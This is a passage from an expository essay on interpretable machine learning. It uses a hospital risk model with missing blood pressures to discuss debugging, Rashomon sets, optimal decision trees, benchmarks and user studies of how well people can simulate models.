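Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, and a value below 90 is a warning sign. Nurses often skip the measurement when a patient looks well, and the hospital's database stores a missing reading as 0. Since 0 is below 90, the model treats these patients as if their blood pressure had collapsed. An alert 80-year-old without a reading gets −3 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −1.3, which is a risk of 21%. With a normal reading the sum would be −2.5 and the risk 8%. With only three inputs, a small table can hold every prediction the model is able to make:

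| Patient | Pressure 90 or above | Pressure below 90, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75, alert | 5% | 14% |
| 75 or over, alert | 8% | 21% |
| Under 75, confused | 10% | 27% |
| 75 or over, confused | 15% | 38% |

The training records contained the same zeros, so the weight of 1.2 is wrong too. Suppose half the patients with a stored pressure below 90 really had low pressure, and the other half had no reading and were as healthy as patients with normal pressure. Among alert patients under 75, the model's 14% is then an average of about 5% for the missing readings and 24% for the truly low ones. To predict 24%, the model would need a weight of about 1.8. The bug therefore causes false alarms about healthy patients and makes the model understate the danger to patients in shock.

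Unlike the X-ray marker, this bug doesn't stand out on the page, because any doctor would expect low blood pressure to raise the risk, and 1.2 is a plausible amount.

### What each property exposes and hides

Sparsity leaves fewer inputs to check when a prediction looks wrong. A doctor who doubts the 21% has only three recorded values to compare with the patient, and a systolic pressure of 0 is impossible in someone who is sitting up and talking. With more inputs, such errors are more likely and harder to find. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the 130 or more answers that COMPAS can require, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with 3% for a form with three answers. However, a short formula doesn't show whether an input it leaves out matters. The hospital's model omits oxygen levels, and its three terms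 don't show how many deaths those levels would have predicted.

Because the model is simulatable, the doctor can also redo the sum by hand. If the result matches the 21% on the screen, the software is applying the formula correctly, and the fault must lie in the formula or the inputs. If the screen showed 35% instead, the software would be running some other formula, perhaps because an update reset a parameter. Replacing the 0 with 120 and repeating the sum gives 8%, so this one entry accounts for the whole difference. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, consider the ability to answer such what-if questions a better criterion than simulatability. It is also less demanding, because a reader may be able to tell what one change would do without computing the whole prediction. Neither calculation can reveal a biased label. If the hospital's records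 count only deaths on the ward, they miss patients who went home to die, and the model understates the risk even though the arithmetic is correct.

Additivity lets a reader examine the pressure term without thinking about age or confusion. How much this reveals depends on how finely the term divides the input. The yes-or-no term puts a stored 0 and a true reading of 80 in the same group, which hides the bug. A full curve for pressure would separate them, standing at about 1.8 for readings around 80 and dropping to about 0 for a reading of 0, because the patients with a stored 0 are healthy. A doctor would object, since a person with no blood pressure is not at normal risk. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses additive models with detailed curves because they capture subtle anomalies better than linear models and decision trees do, and it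 reports a similar fault in pneumonia patients' heart rates. The most compact model is therefore not always the easiest to debug. But a curve can also hide a fault, because it averages over situations. A missing pressure might mean a healthy patient in the clinic but, in the emergency room, a patient too ill to wait for the cuff, and the two effects could cancel and leave nothing odd in the curve at 0.

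Monotonicity can expose a bug or hide it, depending on how it is used. The hospital might adopt the rule that predicted risk must never fall as pressure drops below 120. Testing the unconstrained curve against this rule exposes the bug, because the curve breaks the rule at 0. But if the rule is imposed during training, it hides the bug. The algorithm can no longer give patients at 0 a lower risk than patients at 80, so the best fit gives both groups their average, which brings the weight back to 1.2. The rule also cannot detect a term that has the right direction but the wrong size.

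Named concepts help when a neural network supplies an input. Suppose a network reads the nurses' notes and wrongly labels the 80-year-old as confused, which raises the risk to 38%. A nurse who sees "confused: yes" can change it to "no", and the risk returns to 21%. The correction also narrows the search, because any remaining error must come from another input or from the final sum. However, it fixes only that prediction, not the network. The nurse also can't correct anything for which the model has no concept, such as whether anyone measured the pressure. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that experts have to choose the concepts, and that concepts chosen for one task, or even one dataset, do not transfer easily to another.

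A case-based model identifies the past records behind each prediction. It might base the 80-year-old's risk on the five most similar past patients, all with a stored pressure below 90. A doctor who opened their charts would find that some had been in shock and that others had never had a reading. But such a model always finds a nearest case, however poor the match. If the hospital has no past patients on dialysis, the model compares the first dialysis patient with people who have healthy kidneys, and the matches may look reasonable on every recorded input.

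### Which questions a computer can answer

Nobody can read or recompute a model with hundreds of inputs in this way, but a computer may still be able to answer precise questions about its predictions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one type of model more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering that question takes less computation.

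Suppose the ward sounds an alarm when the risk reaches 20%. According to the table above, this happens when pressure is low and the patient is also old or confused. A developer looking into the false alarm for the alert 80-year-old could ask four questions:

- **What is the smallest change that would cancel the alarm?** One input is enough, since a normal pressure lowers the risk to 8%.
- **What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the alarm, whatever the other inputs are?** Low pressure and an age of 75 or over guarantee it, because the risk is then 21% or 38%.
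- **Does a particular set of facts guarantee the alarm?** Low pressure alone does not, because an alert younger patient gets 14%.
- **How many combinations of the other inputs lead to an alarm?** With low pressure fixed, three of the four do.

With 40 yes-or-no inputs, the table of predictions would have about a trillion entries. Barceló and colleagues proved which types of model allow a shortcut:

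| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Checking a given set | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Counting combinations | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and a fast method exists only if widely held conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

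The entry for trees is hard even though a patient's own path through a tree already guarantees the answer. That path may include questions that made no difference, since the branches the patient did not take can lead to the same answer. A smaller set of facts guarantees the alarm only if it rules out every endpoint that gives no alarm. A computer can check one set quickly by crossing out the branches that contradict it and looking at the endpoints that remain. Finding the smallest set is slow because different facts can rule out some of the same endpoints, so the best combination may not include the facts that rule out the most endpoints individually. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 facts out of 40.

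In a linear model, the computer only has to sort the facts by how strongly each one pushes towards the alarm and take them from the top until the alarm is certain. Counting combinations is harder because unequal weights can add up in so many ways, but it is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system. With thirty inputs worth between −5 and 5 points each, there are over a billion combinations but at most 151 different totals, so the computer can add the inputs one at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations reach each total.

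Neural networks do worst overall, and deeper ones can do worse than shallower ones. Barceló and colleagues showed, under a further unproved assumption, that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6 if the weights have limited precision.

For additive models, the answer depends on the type of input and on how the developer built the curves. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that the first three questions are easy if each input can take only a few fixed values, because the computer can look up the highest and lowest point of every curve. With continuous inputs, they remain easy for splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces, but become hard if each curve is a neural network or a collection of boosted trees. In most settings it is also hard to find out whether an input can ever change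 the decision, which a developer might want to know about a suspicious column.

These results describe the worst case, and they measure a computer's effort rather than a person's understanding. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. A tree with a million endpoints still counts as easy for three of the four questions, though no one could read it. A correct answer also describes only the model, so after learning that low pressure and age forced the alarm, the developer must still check the patient's record to find out that the pressure reading was false.

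### Two models to troubleshoot

If the hospital's model were a black box, the developer could fit a surrogate and examine that instead. Rudin objects that "now we must troubleshoot two models rather than one". A surrogate that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. Two models can also agree closely but work differently. In Rudin's example, a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal history without using race, and a surrogate imitates it well with a rule about race, because race is correlated with those two features.

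This is a strong argument against treating an explanation as proof, but a much weaker one against using it as a lead. If a surrogate for the hospital's black box contains the rule that a pressure of 0 means high risk, the developer can run the black box itself on the 80-year-old's record twice, once with 0 and once with 120. If it predicts risks of 21% and 8%, the black box has the bug, however poor the surrogate is elsewhere. Lee and colleagues set a similar standard for interpretability research in general, arguing that a claim about how a model works supports debugging only if a test could prove it false. Murdoch and colleagues also think that imperfect interpretations can be useful if someone checks them, for instance with a further experiment. Rudin comes close to conceding the point when discussing a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. She writes that the developers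 would have noticed the problem with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

Leads take time to check, though. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a false alarm caused by a missing pressure. If the surrogate gives the black box's true reason for 90% of patients, it correctly points to the missing pressure for 18 of the 20. It also gives wrong reasons for 98 of the other 980 patients. If half of those reasons look suspicious, the developer has to sort 18 genuine leads from 49 false ones.

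A bigger problem is that the second model can miss faults in the first. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network and a separate set of rules on the same records of pneumonia patients. One rule implied that asthma lowers the risk of death, so the network had probably learned this too. Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rules had missed, and there were at least two. According to the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an additive model trained much later also lowered the predicted risk for chest pain and heart disease, and the older system had no rules about either. The rules were a rival model, not a surrogate, but a surrogate has the same limitation. It can provide evidence of a bug, but its failure to show one is poor evidence that the black box is sound. An interpretable model's formula includes everything the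 model does, although a reader can still overlook a fault in it, as the weight of 1.2 shows.

### Repairing the data, the term or the model

Once the hospital knows the cause, the most thorough repair is to correct the data and retrain. Staff could recover the missing readings from paper charts, or the database could mark them as missing and the model could have a separate term for that. After retraining, the weight for low pressure would rise to about 1.8, and the term for a missing reading would be close to 0. The separate term may work better than a full set of readings. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) proves that filling in missing values can lower the best achievable performance even if every filled-in value is correct. A nurse's decision to skip the blood pressure reading is evidence that the patient looked well, and filling in the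 reading would remove that evidence.

Filling the gaps with the average reading would create a new bug. Healthy patients without a reading would then share a point on the curve with patients who really have that pressure. Chen, Tan and colleagues found this fault in intensive-care records and concluded that no reasonable edit to the curve could give both groups the right risk. Methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other data distorted an even wider stretch of the curve.

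Retraining may be impossible if the true readings no longer exist, but a developer can change one term of an additive model by hand. Deleting the pressure term gives the alert 80-year-old without a reading the correct 8%, but it gives the same 8% to an 80-year-old in shock. It is better to keep the term but have a stored 0 add nothing, which corrects the first patient and leaves the second at 21%. That is still too low, because the correct weight of 1.8 would give 33%. To set that weight by hand, the developer would have to know how many of the low values were real, and could then probably correct the records instead.

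*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, delete its effect or make it rise throughout while changing it as little as possible. The tool recalculates accuracy for everyone, for the people the edit affects and for any subgroup the user picks. It also logs each edit so the user can undo it.

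Editing is riskier when inputs are correlated. Suppose the hospital's model also used mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, which is nearly always low when systolic pressure is low. Training might then produce a weight of +3.0 for low systolic pressure and −1.8 for low mean pressure. Both weights apply to almost the same patients, so the total is still 1.2 and the predictions hardly change. A doctor who reads the terms one at a time will think the model treats low mean pressure as protective, and may delete that term. The predicted risk for an alert 80-year-old in shock then rises from 21% to 62%. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) found that when inputs depend on each other, terms can cancel out in this way and make additive models much harder to interpret. They reduced the problem by penalizing correlation between the terms during training, without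 much loss of accuracy.

GAM Changer displays one curve at a time, so its developers added a panel that shows how the people affected by an edit differ from everyone else. *GAM Changer* (2021), a paper on the prototype, presents the panel as a way to spot groups that an edit affects disproportionately. When Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk for pneumonia patients over 100, the panel showed that most of the patients affected were women, who live longer. The panel would also show that low systolic and low mean blood pressure occur in the same patients, but the user would still have to decide what to do with the second term.

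Leaving a suspect input out of the training data does not solve the problem either. Without pressure, the weight on confusion would probably rise, because confused patients are more often in shock, and the confusion term would then include the effect of pressure. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana advises developers to keep such inputs, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and edit the terms afterwards. This works well if one term contains the whole unwanted effect, but correlated inputs can split it between several. If an omitted variable has distorted a term, Weld and Bansal suggest adding the variable and retraining as an alternative to setting the term to zero.

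People also disagree about which curves need repair. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a loan model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another participant thought it more objective to retrain until the model learned the expected pattern. But someone who retrains until a curve looks right is also imposing a judgment, and editing the curve in GAM Changer at least leaves a log of it.

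## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A model that people can read and repair is a poor choice if it makes far more mistakes than the black box it replaces. Murdoch and colleagues expect interpretable models to lose accuracy where the underlying relationship is complex. Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models nearly always lose some accuracy, but see no evidence that interpretable models do so in general. The dispute is partly about the mathematical question of how likely it is that an accurate simple model exists, and partly about the measured performance of the simple models that people actually find.

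### Many models with nearly the same error

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the effect into a quantity. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

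R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and θ is 0.05, the set contains every model that gets at most 15% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

ratio = V(R(F, θ)) / V(F)

For a finite class, V counts the models. For a class with continuous parameters, it measures a volume.

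The argument for simple models compares a complex class F₂ with a simpler class F₁ inside it, such as all linear models and the scoring systems among them. Suppose that at least one model in F₁ has a true error, on the whole population, within γ of the best model in F₂. Then, for a loss between 0 and 1 and with probability at least 1 − ε,

L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + √(log(1/ε) / 2n)

Here f̂₁ is the best simple model on n training cases, and L(f₂*) is the true error of the best complex model. The last term allows for an unlucky sample and is about 0.012 with 10,000 cases and ε = 0.05. Because F₁ is small, the training error of a model in F₁ is also a fairly reliable guide to its error on new cases.

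F₁ is more likely to contain such a model when the ratio is higher. If F₁ were a random draw of k models from F₂ and a share r of F₂ were good, the chance of drawing no good models would be roughly (1 − r)ᵏ, which is about 0.5% when r = 1% and k = 526. Semenova and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 complex models and a ratio of 1%, 526 simple models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. With a ratio of 0.1%, it takes 5,156.

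"On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models" acknowledges that nobody chooses scoring systems at random, and it also proves a version of the result without random choice. This version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close by, and that the loss changes only gradually between neighboring models. A large Rashomon set then has room for many separate clusters of good models, each containing a simple one. The first assumption is plausible for some pairs of simple and complex model classes. For example, a step function can approximate a smooth curve as closely as one likes, although a function with hundreds of steps is no longer easy to read.

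The argument has limits. Nobody can check the main assumption of the first theorem, because nobody can compute which models are good on the whole population. A "simple" model is only one that belongs to a smaller class, and its users may still not understand it. Even if a good simple model is proven to exist, finding it can be very slow. A large set can also include models with bad bugs. In the X-ray example, if no model beats the 90% accuracy of the marker model, then with θ = 0.05 the set includes both that model and the one that examines the lungs and is right 85% of the time. A search for the lowest error would pick the marker model.

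Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public classification datasets. They estimated the ratio for each dataset by sampling decision trees with seven questions on every path, and they trained five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the ratio was largest, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about 5 percentage points of one another. Their accuracies were also similar on some datasets where the ratio was small.

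Even the largest ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ percent, mostly because the count includes every way of marking a tree's leaves yes or no. Each tree has 128 leaves, which can be marked in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways. If only one marking of each tree is any good, the ratio cannot exceed about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. The estimates can rank datasets, but they are far too small to use as r in the random-draw calculation. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first. If all of them score about the same, a search for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort.

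### Why noisy data favor simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why so many tables allow many good models. Their answer is noise, by which they mean randomness in the outcomes. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and no model can tell them apart. They trace a path from noise to simple models in four steps:

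1. **Noise makes errors more variable.** If chance flips each label with probability ρ, a model with error e has error e + ρ(1 − 2e) on the noisy labels. With e = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20, the error becomes 0.26. The variance of a yes-or-no error with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. **Variable errors make training scores less reliable.** The main term in their bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with the square root of the variance. In this example it grows by about 46%.
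3. **The analyst retreats to a simpler class.** Validation reveals the gap, and a sensible analyst responds by restricting the model. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation picked shallower trees.
4. **The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** Allowing deeper trees adds bad trees faster than good ones. The ratio fell with complexity across 19 datasets, and for trees they prove that it must fall under certain conditions, one of which is that some inputs are nearly useless.

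They also found that flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets raised the number of good trees on average, even though the class of trees stayed the same. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, they prove directly that noise in the inputs raises the ratio. They say the evidence for a general link between noise and larger sets of good models is still mostly experimental.

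The second step weakens as data accumulate, because the main term in the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many patients halve it. A hospital network with millions of records therefore has less reason to restrict itself to a simple class of models than a single ward does, however random the outcomes are. Biased labels also differ from random noise. If a hospital doesn't count deaths at home, a simple model will learn that bias as readily as a complex one will.

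In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes from this work that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the answers are not random, since a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. On many noisy problems, she says, they "haven't made a dent" because they can't.

### Searching for the best small tree

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was really grading CART, the tree-growing algorithm that he and others published in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time and cannot tell how far its result falls short of the best possible tree. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, presented an algorithm called GOSDT that can. It minimizes

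loss + λ × (number of leaves)

which is the penalized objective from the earlier example of two trees, with λ in place of C.

Trying every tree would take far too long, so GOSDT uses a method called branch and bound. It records the best complete tree found so far and works through partly grown trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still split. The errors in the final leaves are permanent, while further splits could at best remove every error in the other leaves. No completed version of the tree can therefore score better than the permanent errors plus the penalty for the existing leaves.

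Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete tree so far is the 5-leaf tree from that example, which scores 0.17. A partly grown tree has three leaves, and those that won't be split further already misclassify 15% of all cases. This tree and every tree grown from it must score at least 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18, so the algorithm discards them all, perhaps millions of trees.

Other bounds rule out more trees. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which describes GOSDT's predecessor, proves that every question in an optimal tree must apply to at least a share 2λ of the cases. Each extra leaf adds a penalty of λ, so a split has to correct the predictions for at least that share of cases. A leaf that predicts its majority outcome is wrong about at most half of its cases, so at least twice that share must reach it for a split to be worthwhile. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm can ignore any question that would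 apply to fewer than 2% of patients. GOSDT also detects when different series of questions lead to the same group of cases, and solves the problem for that group only once.

The search still takes a lot of computation. GOSDT needs yes-or-no inputs, so a measurement such as blood pressure becomes a separate question for every gap between observed values. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for a run of about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proposes a compromise that searches fully near the top of the tree and chooses splits one at a time below.

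Rudin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Monk 2, a classic test problem:

| | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.74% | 69.44% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.07% | 73.15% |

The smaller tree is more accurate because CART did not find better trees. Both models are decision trees trained in different ways, so comparing them does not show how accurate either is relative to a black box.

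Monk 2 is also an artificial puzzle with a hidden rule. The answer is yes when exactly two of six attributes take their first listed value, which is true of 142 of the 432 possible cases. Always answering no would be right 67.1% of the time, so neither tree has learned much. An additive model with pairwise terms can express the rule exactly. It starts at −3.5, adds 3 for every attribute with its first value and subtracts 2 for every pair of such attributes. The total is 0.5 when exactly two attributes have their first value and negative otherwise. For this problem, the form of the model matters more than how thoroughly the algorithm searches for a tree.

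### How explainable boosting machines fit their curves

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that builds its curves from thousands of tiny corrections. Training starts with the same prediction for everyone. Suppose this is a 10% risk of death, and 20% of the patients aged 75 or over died. The algorithm fits a tree with only a few leaves to the current errors, using age alone, and the tree's prediction steps up at about 75. The algorithm adds a small fraction of that step, perhaps a hundredth, to the age curve. It then recalculates everyone's error and does the same for blood pressure and each remaining input. It repeats this cycle until the error on held-out cases stops falling.

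Each tree uses a single input, so the sum of all the trees that use age is a step function that a reader can plot. Making small updates and rotating strictly through the inputs also keeps the algorithm from assigning a shared effect entirely to the first input. After fitting the single-input curves, the algorithm looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors and fits a grid for each of the most useful pairs in the same way.

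Ordinary boosted trees, such as those in the widely used program XGBoost, also add up many small corrections, but each tree can combine several inputs, so the sum doesn't separate into curves. An EBM can't capture effects that depend on three or more inputs at once, or on pairs of inputs it leaves out. How much accuracy it loses depends on how strong those effects are in the data.

### Benchmarks on tables

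In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real-world tables. They tested nine methods on the 137 tables with a numeric outcome and seven on the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, in more than 700,000 training runs. They limited ordinary decision trees to six levels so that people could still read them.

For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with additive neural networks and polynomial regression. Nearest neighbors, decision trees and plain linear models were weaker. When Billa and colleagues compared the raw scores, EBMs' lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did badly, but the others overlapped too much to rank. One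 would expect this overlap if many of these tables have large Rashomon sets.

GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, but it took about a hundred times as long and its predictions were slightly worse. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reports that optimal trees are on average both smaller and more accurate. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement about accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, a major advantage of optimal trees was that they directly optimize the target, such as accuracy. Billa and colleagues ranked methods by the F1 score, which combines the share of yes predictions that are correct with the share of true yes cases that the model finds. They also noticed that GOSDT was sensitive to imbalance between the two outcomes.

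This benchmark includes only interpretable methods, so it doesn't measure how their accuracy compares with that of a black box. It does show a trade-off among interpretable models, since adding polynomial terms to a linear model improved its predictions of numerical outcomes but made the formula longer and harder to follow. Billa and colleagues cite Kruschel and colleagues' earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and colleagues also point to individual cases, such as a very small model that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

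Meanwhile, black-box models for tabular data have improved. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of labeled and new cases, and it predicts outcomes for the new ones without further training. According to *TabTune* (2025), such tabular foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score on 49 classification datasets was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047.

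Neural networks' lead over boosted trees has grown quickly. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. In one of its tables, the best neural network had 1,569 points and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, had 1,532, nearly an even match. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place for a version of TabPFN across all 51 datasets. By November, Kumo-Tabular, another pre-trained network, had overtaken the standard TabPFN-3.5, with 1,957 points to 1,859 in the ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026).

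Medical data give a more mixed picture. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports these scores, where higher is better:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

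The differences for diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between runs, but those for intensive care are larger. The newer networks are therefore not always more accurate, and two of the cases where they are most clearly less accurate involve hospital records, where outcomes are hard to predict. Still, an average gain of 2 to 4 points over many tables is hard to reconcile with Rudin's statement that complex networks bring no real improvement on noisy problems, unless the gains come mainly from the less noisy tables.

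These figures compare black boxes with one another, so they don't show how far an EBM would be behind. But an interpretable model that ties with XGBoost no longer necessarily ties with the best black box. The Rashomon argument can still hold, because Semenova and colleagues used a tolerance of 5 percentage points in their 2019 experiments, and a gap of 2 to 4 points is within it. The two sides can therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether there is a trade-off. Three extra errors per hundred may be acceptable in a model that staff can check, but not in one that screens for a deadly disease. The newer type of model also gives its users little to check. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside TabPFN, but describes the understanding of how such networks compute their predictions as very limited.

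### Images and text

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues claimed that many techniques make neural networks substantially more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, even on the hardest vision benchmarks. Their examples include the case-based bird classifier and the concept bottleneck models. These are only partly interpretable, so the claim is about adding structure to a complex model rather than replacing it with a simple one. The argument from noise doesn't support this claim, because the right label for a photograph rarely depends on chance.

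Developers now often start from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images. An interpretable model that matched the networks of 2021 may not match foundation models, whose greater capability has not made them easier to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared four foundation models with two older-style networks trained on labeled pictures. They used a separate method to split each network's internal activity into thousands of features, and showed participants images that strongly activated a given feature. Participants then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

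On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the larger of the two older-style networks scored 86, while the foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 79.7. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three vision tasks. The clicking scores had correlations of −0.48 with performance on classifying images, −0.54 on outlining objects and 0.12 on telling which parts of a picture belong to the same object.

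Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six networks, a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to be significant, so the results are also compatible with a moderate trade-off. The interpretability scores did correlate, at 0.91, with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image. DINOv3, a foundation model whose training encourages such local features, scored 79.6, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. Despite its lower score, people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, which is a hazard for anyone who hopes to find bugs by looking at features. The study extracted features from black boxes after training, so it cannot settle whether networks designed to be interpretable lose accuracy.

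The case that interpretable models can be as accurate as complex ones is weaker for text. Rudin and colleagues made their claim about vision, and Rudin later grouped language with vision as an area that complex networks dominate. The language model Steerling-8B predicted less well with only 16 concepts, which shows a trade-off within a single model. But some predictions from text or images are noisy. A model might use the same radiograph to predict whether a bone is fractured, which is nearly certain, and whether the patient will fall again within a year, which is partly chance. Noise depends on the outcome being predicted, so the argument for simple models may apply to some predictions from notes and scans, if the inputs can first be turned into a few meaningful quantities.

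### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

A benchmark compares algorithms on the same data with the same score. Rudin and colleagues object that developers in real projects repair the data and train again, and that a benchmark doesn't measure how much easier an interpretable model makes this. In the hospital example with missing blood pressures, the test records contain the same false zeros as the training records, so a flexible black box can score better than the three-term model by learning that patients with a stored 0 are healthy. Interpretability would then appear to reduce accuracy. The benchmark wouldn't show that a doctor could have found the fault by reading a finer additive curve, or that the black box will go wrong when the hospital starts to measure everyone.

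Preparing data for a benchmark can also remove the data problems that lead to such discoveries. Billa and colleagues dropped columns with more than 30% missing values and then every row that still had a gap, because most of their methods cannot handle missing data. This makes the comparison fair, and few of their tables had many gaps, but it removes a common source of bugs. Missing values stored as 0 would have stayed in the data, because this filtering treats them as ordinary numbers.

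None of this proves the stronger half of Rudin's third principle, that interpretability often leads to better accuracy. To test that, some teams would have to use interpretable models and others black boxes, all starting from the same uncorrected data, and then compare their final systems on new cases. Individual projects such as Rudin's work on New York's power grid, where engineers' comments on readable models helped correct the data, have no such comparison group. A team could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result, which would keep the corrections and any accuracy advantage the black box has. But when the data change again after deployment, the team would have to find the next fault in a model it cannot read.

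## Experiments on whether people understand simpler models

Those who argue that interpretable models are easier to debug assume that people can follow such models, and that people who follow a model will notice when it goes wrong. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by having laypeople do simple tasks, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded evaluation. The results support the first assumption much better than the second.

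### Working out a model's answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability by asking people to work through models by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each participant was given a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability) and a small neural network. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two were worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and sum. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't guess the answer from experience.

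Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one set of inputs, with blanks to fill in. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer without providing blanks.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

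Random guessing would get 50% on each question and about 25% on both. The ranking is what most researchers would expect, and the network's 54% is not distinguishable from guessing. But even with the tree, more than a third of participants got at least one answer wrong, and on the first question they did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the network. The logistic regression worksheet had weights such as −0.26 and ended with an exponent. A scoring system with whole-number points would probably have been easier, but the study did not include one.

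Slack and colleagues also looked for a measure that could replace such experiments. They counted the operations a computer performs to reach the answer, which came to 17 for a path of five questions through one tree and 32 for a path of ten. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its type. Some people spent more than 30 minutes on one network, which most would consider longer than the "reasonable time" that Lipton's definition requires.

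### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

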